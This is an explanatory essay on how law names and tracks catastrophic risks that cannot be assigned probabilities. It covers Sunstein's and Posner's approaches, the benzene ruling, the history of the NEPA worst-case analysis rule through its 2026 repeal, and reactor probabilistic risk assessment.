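# How law names and tracks catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify

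## Why law has difficulty with risks that have no agreed probability

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, such as from a reactor meltdown, a tsunami on a crowded coast, a pandemic started with an engineered virus, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Each law that deals with such risks sets its own threshold for how large the harm must be. Scientists can estimate the odds of some catastrophes fairly well. Asteroid impacts, for example, leave craters, and astronomers can count the asteroids whose orbits pass near the Earth. Other catastrophes have happened only once or twice, or never, and experts' estimates of their probability can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

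Legal institutions have to deal with risks whether or not there is an agreed probability. A regulator decides whether to write a rule, a court decides whether a company should have seen the harm coming, and a company's lawyers decide whether to warn its investors. All three usually start from evidence of how often a harm occurs. Without that evidence, it is unclear what the law requires anyone to do, even when everyone agrees that the harm would be enormous.

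### Legal legibility

A risk is legally legible when it has a legal name, someone is obliged to look for it, their findings are recorded, and the record has consequences, such as a fine, a lawsuit or an order to close a plant. The term adapts an idea from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that early states knew very little about their own land and people. They had no detailed maps and no common measure that would let an official in the capital compare one village with another. Officials solved this problem by simplifying, and Scott likened the results to "abridged maps" that left out whatever the officials had no use for. A tax map, for example, shows who owns which plot. *Scott's social imagination* (2010) recounts that Scott began by asking why states so often treat people who move around as enemies. An official can do little about a person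 or a risk that appears in no record.

Scott meant much of this as a warning. In a later essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he again described states that recorded only a forest's timber and overlooked the food, medicine and shelter that people also took from it. Lawmakers run the same danger when they track a risk nobody can measure through a proxy, something they can measure instead. For example, the computing power used to train an AI model is easy to count but is an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is.

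A probability is not one of the four parts of legal legibility, and having one does not ensure that officials will act. The American appeals judge Richard Posner gives an example in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008). Before New Orleans flooded in 2005, the Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual chance of such a flood at 0.33%, or almost 10% over thirty years. Officials had a name for the risk, an agency looking at it and an estimate on file, but nothing forced them to act on the estimate in time.

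### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" whether or not the chance of an outcome can be measured. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time, but he did not consider a roulette wheel uncertain in this sense.

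In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives regulators terms for different degrees of uncertainty. Under *risk*, an official can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, the official can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under *ignorance*, the official cannot even list the outcomes. Sunstein adds an intermediate case, *bounded uncertainty*, in which we know only that a probability lies within a range, say between 1% and 5%. A narrow range is nearly as useful as a known probability, but a range from 1% to 99% is nearly useless.

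Legal writers often use the term *deep uncertainty*. Weisbach (2015), in the *Introduction* to a collection on legal decision making, treats it as another name for Knightian uncertainty. A slightly wider definition is more useful in law, one that covers any situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or cannot list all the outcomes. A regulator facing a new technology often has both problems.

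Some economists deny that there are risks to which no probability can be assigned. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they attached a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that these would tell us nothing about the real odds of the dangers the dogs face. He adds an example from the philosopher Jon Elster: a political scientist could be made to name the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but probably nobody would act on the answer. Sunstein's reply seems right for law. An official can always get a number from an expert, but will have difficulty defending the choice of that number in court if an equally qualified expert offers one ten thousand times smaller and no data exist to choose between them.

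Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, because air pollution, food safety and workplace accidents provide plenty of past cases. He allows that a new technology or the first weeks of a pandemic may be exceptions. AI is one of his examples, and he sees no basis for saying whether the probability that it produces horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20% or 60%. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, likewise find no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though that share doesn't measure the probability of such a catastrophe.

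Waiting sometimes helps, since new data can turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into measurable risk. The version of the White House's guidance to American regulators that applied until 2023 allowed them to defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs. An agency that knows too little to calculate the value of acting usually can't calculate the cost of waiting either.

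### A break-even calculation

Suppose that an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and that a safeguard costing $100 million a year would prevent it entirely. The safeguard pays for itself if the expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its annual probability, is at least $100 million. Dividing the cost by the harm gives the break-even probability:

$100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 10,000 per year.

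A regulator can apply a threshold of 1 in 10,000 without knowing a risk's exact probability, as long as it knows whether the probability is above or below the threshold. But if experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million, they don't settle which.

| Annual probability | Expected loss per year | Compared with the safeguard's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 100 times as large |
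| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | equal |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | one hundredth |

The safeguard's expected benefits far exceed its cost at the highest probability estimate, but come to only one cent per dollar spent at the lowest. Cost-benefit analysis cannot settle whether the safeguard is worthwhile, because the break-even probability falls within the range of disputed estimates.

Averaging the experts' estimates does not solve the problem. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1 million is about 1 in 200, which puts the expected loss at $5 billion and makes the safeguard clearly worthwhile. The geometric average, which people often prefer for numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, is exactly 1 in 10,000, and at that probability the safeguard only breaks even. The choice of averaging method would therefore decide whether to guard against a trillion-dollar loss, and the regulator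 has no evidence about which method to use.

Break-even analysis works when the whole range of possible benefits is above or below the cost. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. In his example of a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the analysis fails because it can't show which is larger.

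### Why American regulators need numbers

Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rulemaking since 1981, according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the analysis behind every significant regulation and must approve the rule. Cost-benefit techniques suit harms whose probability analysts can state with reasonable confidence. Legal Planet describes a "major blind spot" for other harms, and decision theorists have not agreed on how to deal with them. An analyst who cannot put a figure on a harm may leave it out of the total, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

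Courts also demand evidence of how large a risk is. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on benzene, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of gasoline, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. It had good evidence that benzene causes leukemia at high doses. Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 parts per million in badly ventilated workshops developed the disease at a rate of 13 cases per 100,000, compared with a normal rate of 6. An interim study of two Ohio factories found at least five times the expected rate. But OSHA had no comparable evidence for exposure at 10 parts per million. It relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no dose is safe unless someone proves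 otherwise and to set the limit as low as industry can manage.

The Court held the rule invalid. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the statute required safe workplaces, not risk-free ones, so OSHA had to find a "significant risk" before it could set a limit. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor.

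Stevens added that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths. It could err on the side of overprotection so long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. It could also order monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and use the results to check whether the limit was right. Only four of the nine justices backed the requirement of a significant-risk finding, and only three signed the part with the two sets of odds. The fifth vote for the ruling came from Justice William Rehnquist, who thought Congress had given the agency no usable standard. The other four justices dissented.

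Stevens left every risk between one in a thousand and one in a billion to the agency's judgment, and those two figures differ by a factor of a million. He also thought the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. OSHA could have followed workers who were breathing benzene and counted the cases, though it didn't. Nobody can do that for an accident that has never happened. In the trillion-dollar example, a regulator could cite the experts who say 1 in 100 as reputable scientific opinion, the industry could cite those who say 1 in 1 million, and much would depend on how far the judges were willing to defer to the regulator.

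### The European rule on precaution

The EU treaties, by contrast, base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which lets officials act against a possible harm before the science is settled. In 2000 the European Commission said that the principle applies only when a preliminary, objective scientific evaluation shows reasonable grounds for concern. Nobody has to prove that the harm will occur or state its probability. In *Artegodan*, an EU court was willing to treat precaution as a general principle of EU law, and EU legislators have applied it to product safety, animal feed and waste incineration.

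The Commission's test falls between two better-known formulas. The Rio Declaration, adopted by governments in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, goes much further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. OSHA's policy on carcinogens resembled the Wingspread formula, and the Supreme Court objected to it because it made industry prove that a safe level existed.

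The precautionary principle removes uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it is much less help in deciding how much to do. With the trillion-dollar harm, a European regulator could act on the high estimates if the experts had some scientific evidence for them, which is better than waiting for agreement. But the regulator would still not know whether to spend $100 million or $5 billion a year, or whether to ban the activity.

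Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact legal contours. Even if courts accepted the argument, a general duty on every state would not settle who must look for the danger or what sort of record they must keep.

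### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Sunstein has tried to bring precaution closer to a decision rule. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He suggested that regulators facing such risks might do best to follow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with an example that Sunstein repeats. Under option A, you either get $100 or get shot. Under option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take B because its worst outcome is much less bad. Gardiner, following John Rawls, thinks this rule makes sense when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the outcome avoided is one a person could hardly accept. He also requires the threat to be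 realistic, so that nobody has to plan for every disaster someone can imagine.

Critics have complained that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein answers, convincingly, that this complaint assumes the probabilities are known. He presses a better objection himself, which is that the condition about caring little for the gains almost never holds in regulation. Eliminating the worst case costs money and may also cause deaths. Removing every worst case from AI would mean giving up large gains in health and safety, and doing the same for pandemics might mean that people stay at home forever. A precaution can also have a catastrophic worst case of its own, and then maximin gives no clear reason to prefer it. Sunstein notes in passing that Gardiner's filter has a problem too, because calling a threat unrealistic requires a judgment about its probability, and maximin is meant for cases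 where nobody can make that judgment.

Sunstein has therefore become more guarded. In *Maximin*, a 2020 essay, he calls the maximin rule generally a bad idea for regulation and attractive only under four conditions. One is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then lead to the same result. By 2024 he was asking regulators to compare how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes with what they would lose by ruling it out. Suppose a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Maximin would have regulators ban it, which makes little sense. If the possible loss were a million deaths, the same rule would look much more sensible. The comparison doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a rough idea of how bad each outcome is, which regulators also lack under true ignorance.

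### Posner's case for cost-benefit analysis

Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* argues that governments neglect extreme risks, and that cost-benefit analysis can correct the neglect even when the probabilities are little better than guesses. One of his methods, "inverse cost-benefit analysis", divides what society spends each year to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability that the spending implies. A government that spends $1 million a year to prevent a trillion-dollar loss is acting as if the odds were one in a million, even if no official has stated that figure. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, explains and criticizes the method.

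This method works well for asteroids. Posner put spending at about $4 million a year, and the cost of a two-kilometer asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. The spending implies odds of roughly 1 in 800 million a year, while the scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000. No plausible correction would close that gap, and Parson agrees that governments should have been doing more.

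Parson's main objection is that the method fails when the probability is unknown. His example is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A few people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert everything around it until the Earth was gone. Posner valued that loss at $600 trillion and took the chance to be 1 in 10 million per year. Over ten years of operation, after discounting, the risk then costs about $500 million, which turns the collider's $400 million net benefit into a $100 million net loss. But physicists at the European laboratory CERN had put the upper bound at 1 in 500 million, which reduces the cost of the risk to $10 million. Brookhaven's own team gave upper bounds from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on its assumptions. By Posner's arithmetic, the cost would then range from about $100 billion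 down to $10,000.

Parson concludes that anyone can reverse the verdict with a defensible change to the inputs, and suspects that people often produce such figures to justify decisions they have already made on other grounds. He grants that the exercise makes people ask what the collider is for and what could go wrong. Another weakness of inverse analysis is that it relies only on how much a government spends. If no available measure would make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible the disaster.

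### Legal tools that work without an agreed number

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for decision theorists to settle these questions. They have a few tools that can help while a risk still has no agreed probability.

- A **definition** gives a risk its legal name and usually a minimum size, as California's AI statute does for catastrophic risk.
- A **disclosure duty** makes the people who know most about a risk describe it to regulators, investors or the public; from 1978 to 1986, for example, American environmental rules made federal agencies describe the worst case when important facts were missing.
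- A **risk register** is a maintained list of risks, each with an assessed likelihood and impact and usually an official who is responsible for it.
- A **threshold** is a line whose crossing triggers a legal duty, and lawmakers can draw it in deaths, money, computing power, the capabilities of an AI model, or probability.
- An **incident report** tells the authorities about an accident or a near miss soon after it happens, and enough of them, over enough years, can supply the frequencies that nobody had at the start.

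## The American rule that agencies describe the worst case, 1978 to 2026

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on January 1, 1970. The act requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or granting a permit for a port. The statement sets out the effects the agency expects and compares the project with its alternatives. Opponents who think the statement is inadequate can sue, and a judge can stop the project until the agency corrects the statement. The agency may then go ahead, however harmful the effects it has described.

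Agencies often don't know what a project will do. In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this did not excuse them from writing an environmental impact statement, because the National Environmental Policy Act implies some reasonable forecasting. Five years later the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the Act, issued binding rules for all agencies. One of them, 40 CFR 1502.22, covered missing information and in some cases required agencies to describe the worst that could happen. The official record contains no explanation of why the Council chose this requirement. In a 1985 Federal Register notice, the Council supposed that the aim had been to stop agencies from giving uncertainties no weight.

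### The 1978 text

The Federal Register (1986) reprints the 1978 rule, which took an agency through four steps.

1. If information about a significant adverse effect was missing or scientifically uncertain, the agency always had to say so.
2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives, and the overall cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it and include it.
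3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If the agency then decided to proceed, it had to write a worst-case analysis and give some idea of how likely or unlikely that case was.

The fourth step asked only for an indication of likelihood, so an agency with no data could presumably write that the event was very unlikely and say no more. The Council had added this requirement after commenters complained that its draft put too much emphasis on remote dangers. In 1981 it told agencies, as an example, that if nobody knows how many young fish a cooling-water plant would suck in, they must consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. The Council also wanted agencies to describe a range of milder, more likely outcomes alongside the catastrophe.

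### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

In 1978 a private company and a utility owned by the city of Galveston, Texas, applied to build an oil terminal in Galveston Bay for supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons. The tankers already using the bay averaged 50,000 tons. The bay is a nursery for fish, and 98% of the Texas commercial fishing industry depended on species that spend part of their lives there, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the first appeals court ruling on the worst-case duty.

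The Army Corps of Engineers had to approve the project. In its impact statement, the Corps modeled an average spill over 24 hours, the limit of the models at the time, and concluded that any spill would have only a minor impact on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted to know what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo inside the bay. The trial judge agreed that a 24-hour model could not support a conclusion about "any spill", but upheld the statement because he thought a worst-case analysis would be guesswork.

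The appeals court disagreed. The Corps had argued that it could ignore such a remote event, but the judges answered that the rule contained no exception for remote events. The agency had to indicate how improbable the worst case was, and the official who decided on the permits could then discount it. The trial judge had also wanted the Sierra Club to show how the Corps could do an accurate analysis. That would have made the rule useless, since it applied only where nobody had an accurate method. The appeals court asked for enough real information to base a projection on, and found that existing knowledge of the bay's tides and currents was sufficient.

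The court limited the duty in a footnote, which allowed the Corps to ignore "phantasmagoria hypothesized without a firm basis in evidence" and disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely.

The ruling allowed the Corps to grant the permits again once it had rewritten the statement. The judges were also uneasy that a consulting firm hired by the port's promoters seemed to have written most or all of the statement, and that the Corps had had little time to review it. Nobody had raised this on appeal, so the court only advised caution.

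### Herbicides in Oregon

In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, widened the duty. The Bureau of Land Management sprayed forests near Medford, Oregon, with herbicides to kill plants that competed with timber. One of its experts admitted that scientists were unsure whether the herbicide 2,4-D caused cancer, and the Bureau did not contest the trial court's finding that nobody knew what dose was safe, or whether any dose was. The Bureau argued that it had to analyze a worst case only if that case was probable. It also relied on the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of the herbicides, and said that the duty did not cover environmental assessments, the shorter documents it used to update its impact statement each year. The court rejected all three arguments.

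The judges noted a difference from the Galveston case, where everyone agreed that a supertanker could lose its cargo but was unlikely to, and the uncertainty was about the effects. In Oregon, nobody knew the probability of any harm. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (1984) called the ruling an "unprecedented and illogical expansion" of agencies' obligations, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

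The Bureau meanwhile wrote a worst-case analysis for the forests around Eugene. A district judge found it inadequate because it did not assume that the herbicides cause cancer (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), holding that the analysis had to start by assuming the herbicides were unsafe and then cover a range of possible outcomes and their likelihood.

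The same ruling covered the Forest Service, which had kept spraying in the Five Rivers Valley after reports of miscarriages and birth defects and had done no research of its own into them. The judges held that an agency might have to do original research if adequate data did not exist. They stopped all spraying under both programs until the agencies complied.

### The argument over speculation

In August 1983 the Council proposed new guidance under which agencies would analyze a worst case only if it passed an initial probability threshold. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 rules as the Council's general counsel, thought this would destroy the rule. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) wrote that nobody in their right mind would go forward with a nuclear plant that had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years. The rule existed for improbable catastrophes,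 and a probability threshold would remove those first. Despite the industry's good safety record, nobody builds reactors in the middle of San Francisco because of the harm an accident could do there.

Yost also denied that the rule was much of a burden. Agencies had filed 1,033 impact statements in 1981, but that figure included drafts and supplements, so the statements covered fewer than 500 projects. Courts had published fewer than five decisions on worst-case analysis in four years.

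The Council withdrew the guidance in February 1984. That December it asked the public what should replace the rule, and in August 1985 it proposed dropping the worst-case duty. Business sent the largest share of comments in both rounds.

| Author of comment | Reply to the 1984 questions | Reply to the 1985 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Business and industry | 68 | 81 |
| Private citizens | 19 | 39 |
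| Public interest groups | 33 | 30 |
| Federal agencies | 23 | 15 |
| State governments | 16 | 14 |
| Local governments | – | 4 |
| Congress or legislators | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **161** | **184** |

Most commenters in both rounds saw problems with worst-case analysis but accepted that agencies had to deal with missing information somehow. Many complained that the task had no limit, because adding another variable can always make a worst case worse. The psychologist Paul Slovic, a leading researcher on how people judge risk, told the Council he was not surprised that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis", since the rule had no visible link to the disciplines that study uncertainty. The Council came to agree. It wrote that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", and cited the Eugene case, in which the Bureau had insisted that no credible data linked its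 herbicides to cancer at any dose.

Opponents of the change replied that no court had ordered a worst-case analysis without some scientific evidence to support it. The Council did not try to rebut this, but answered that it now considered the method flawed. Another commenter suspected that agencies resisted the analysis because they did not want to admit what their favored programs might do. The Council conceded that a worst-case analysis was not impossible to prepare.

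The opponents seem to have been right about the court cases. The Fifth Circuit had expressly excluded fantasies, and in the Medford case the government's own expert had admitted the uncertainty. But Slovic also had a point. The worst case at Galveston was limited by the amount of oil the tanker carried, while the herbicide program had no such limit. The rule gave no guidance on how many things an agency should assume would go wrong at once.

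### The 1986 amendment

The Council published its final text on April 25, 1986. Agencies still had to disclose that information was missing, and still had to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant. If they could not obtain it, the impact statement now had to include:

- a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
- a statement of how the information was relevant to evaluating reasonably foreseeable significant harm;
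- a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence;
- the agency's own evaluation of the impacts, using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

The text defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include impacts with catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis of such impacts had to have the support of credible scientific evidence, avoid pure conjecture, and stay within the "rule of reason", the judges' name for a common-sense limit on what an impact statement must cover.

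When the Council dropped the worst-case requirement, it also stopped requiring agencies to give probabilities, though it encouraged them to do so when they had fairly reliable ones. It removed the duty to weigh the project's benefits against the risk while writing the statement, on the ground that this belonged to the final decision. Some commenters wanted the Council to require formal risk assessment instead, but it refused because the gaps in knowledge were too varied and any method it chose might soon be out of date. It did add one requirement that favored critics of a project. Agencies had to report responsible opposing views with scientific credibility, rather than simply pick the view that suited them.

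Yost was writing about the 1983 draft. The 1986 text does not expressly screen out risks by their likelihood, but Weiss (1988) read it as setting a qualitative probability threshold in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, and supported it for that reason.

The Galveston spill would probably have passed the three filters, because everyone accepted that it could happen and there were data on the bay. The herbicides are a harder case, because the Bureau said it had no credible evidence of harm, while the court thought the gap in the evidence was the reason to do the analysis. The filters are therefore more likely to exclude new hazards that have left little evidence than familiar accidents that are merely improbable. The litigation over terrorism at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California again raised the question of whether an agency may leave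 out an event because it cannot estimate the probability.

The Council was writing soon after the December 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. It said the new text would do more than the old one to prevent such disasters, because agencies would concentrate on foreseeable impacts. It gave no example of an accident that agencies would identify under the new text but miss under the old one.

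### The Supreme Court and the Methow Valley

The Ninth Circuit kept ordering worst-case analyses after the Council abolished the requirement. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only codified earlier court decisions, so the duty outlasted the rule. In *Worst Case Analysis*, Masterman (1989), a former acting deputy general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, traced this idea to one sentence in the Galveston opinion. The same opinion called the worst-case analysis an innovation and found that the Act's literal language did not require it. The Ninth Circuit repeated the sentence in its herbicide rulings, and by 1987 it was citing those rulings as authority.

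One of the 1987 cases concerned a ski resort on national forest land in the Methow Valley in Washington State. The Forest Service did not know how the resort would affect a migratory herd of mule deer. The Ninth Circuit held that if the agency could not find out, it had to analyze the worst case, presumably the loss of the herd. Another concerned a dam in Oregon that might muddy a valued river.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ski resort ruling. Justice Stevens, who had also written the main opinion in the benzene case, held that neither the Act nor earlier decisions required a worst-case analysis, and that the Council on Environmental Quality could replace its own rule. He explained that the Act allows agencies to make unwise decisions as long as they are informed.

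### The repeal and the Seven County ruling

The 1986 text lasted almost forty years with small changes. The Council's power to bind other agencies came from an order that President Carter issued in 1977, and President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. The Council concluded that it might have no authority to issue binding rules without the order. It removed all of its NEPA regulations through an interim rule published on February 25, 2025, and made the removal final on January 8, 2026. It received about 108,000 public submissions, most of them form letters and about 457 of them unique, but they did not change its decision (Federal Register, 2026). The Council now lists its earlier rules for reference only.

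Between the two dates, the Supreme Court made impact statements harder to challenge. A lower court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for limiting its study of the upstream and downstream effects of an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. On May 29, 2025, the justices ruled 8–0 that the Board did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place, and that the lower court should have given it substantial deference, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). That deference covers both the scope and the content of an impact statement. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one.

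The Sierra Club won the Galveston case because the judges deferred to the Council, whose rule was stricter than the Corps wanted. The Council no longer has a rule, and judges must now defer to the agency whose statement is in dispute. If an agency decides that a catastrophe is too speculative to describe, opponents will find it much harder to persuade a court to intervene.

In mid-2025, the departments of Energy, Defense, the Interior, Agriculture and Transportation, among others, issued their own new procedures. The Corps has a separate set for permits like the one it granted at Galveston. No government-wide rule on missing information binds agencies any longer, so each agency's own procedures determine whether it must write the four statements. Some of those procedures are guidance, which is easier to change than a regulation and harder to enforce in court.

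The Act, which Congress amended in 2023, still applies to all agencies. It requires them to describe the reasonably foreseeable effects of a project and to use reliable data. An agency deciding how full a review a project needs must do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and time are not unreasonable. This wording resembles the second step of the 1978 rule, except that an agency can more easily call a cost "unreasonable" than "exorbitant". The Act does not mention low-probability catastrophes.

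### What the duty changed in practice

At first agencies mostly ignored the worst-case rule. The Council reviewed compliance in 1980 and found that impact statements "rarely even address this requirement". The rule mattered when somebody sued, and its main effect in those cases was delay.

After the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers lost the Galveston case, it simulated 36 worst-case oil spills for four versions of the project. Its *Draft supplement to final environmental impact statement* fills two volumes, of 344 and 655 pages, and describes the large spills as highly unlikely. The trial judge had been too pessimistic about whether such an analysis could be done, though a thousand pages is a lot for the public to read. According to Meisner (1986), in *Analysis of a Worst Case Oil Spill Requirement for a Galveston, Texas*, oil prices and imports had changed by then, and the delay had probably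 made the port uneconomic. Meisner concluded that including the analysis from the start would have been better on both economic and environmental grounds.

The Forest Service region that covers California stopped spraying herbicides after the Oregon decision and had still not resumed five years later, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. In the worst case the region eventually studied, a helicopter sprayed someone by mistake, and the same person also entered a treated area and consumed contaminated food and water. Such a person could be in significant danger, while most residents and visitors would receive less than one ten-thousandth of the dose that caused ill effects in laboratory studies. Critics of the rule had complained that analysts could pile one misfortune on another, and this scenario did. But people living near the forests could also learn from it what sort of exposure to avoid,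 which they could not have learned from an average dose.

In 1985 a federal court in Oregon rejected an impact statement on spraying against gypsy moths because its worst-case analysis was so technical that it broke the Council's rule on clarity, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985). Masterman feared that agencies would spend their limited money on worst cases that officials then dismissed as guesswork, and would neglect better methods of assessing risk.

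The law required agencies to include the analysis but did not require them to act on its findings. A judge could halt the spraying because the Bureau had not described the worst case, but would have had to let it resume once the Bureau did so, however alarming the description. The cases offer little evidence that an agency ever chose a safer project because of a worst case it had written down. They do show that agencies admitted gaps in knowledge they had previously passed over, and that opponents gained time.

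## Reactor accident probabilities in American nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulators had a worst-case estimate some twenty years before the Council on Environmental Quality asked other agencies for theirs. In 1957, while Congress was debating who should pay for a reactor accident, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory responded with a study, WASH-740. WASH-740 considered a reactor that suddenly lost its cooling water while the emergency cooling and the sealed containment building also failed. It estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

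The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely a catastrophic reactor accident was and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes the AEC's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September without a better estimate of the odds, which it did not need to settle who would pay for an accident. Plant owners had to buy as much insurance as private companies would sell them, then about $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability to victims at that combined $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the Brookhaven scenario. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner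 must contribute after an accident. The cap has risen a great deal since 1957 but remains in place.

The AEC wanted to know the probability of an accident because opponents of nuclear power kept quoting the estimate of 3,400 deaths. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, and the results were worse because reactors were now larger and held more radioactive material. The AEC then looked for a probability that would put the results in context. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate gave odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. Wellock notes that even at the higher of those probabilities, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident.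 The AEC published neither the update nor the probability estimates.

When the National Environmental Policy Act came into force, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) still relied on judgment to estimate the probability of the most severe reactor accidents. It put the figure at about 1 in 100 million and left these accidents out of its environmental impact statements as too unlikely to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support the figure with more than judgment.

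### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of accidents that have never happened by using failures that engineers can count, such as those of pumps and valves. It combines the failure rates along each chain of events that could lead to an accident. An *event tree* starts with one failure and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

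Here is a small event tree with invented numbers. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either one can keep the core cool. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. In that case the core melts, and the containment building leaks 1 time in 10. The probability of a large release is:

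1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100 million per reactor-year.

The multiplication is valid only if one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose both pumps draw power from the same switchboard, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and a meltdown becomes eleven times as likely. Engineers call the loss of both pumps from a single fault a common-cause failure.

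| Outcome, per reactor-year | Pumps fail independently | Pumps share a switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, core survives | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Core melts, containment leaks | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 9 million |

Even if the pumps never failed on their own, the chance of losing both would fall only from 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. If the containment's cooling equipment runs off the same switchboard, a large release becomes about 100 times as likely as in the first calculation. An analyst who doesn't know about the switchboard will get an answer that is far too low, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

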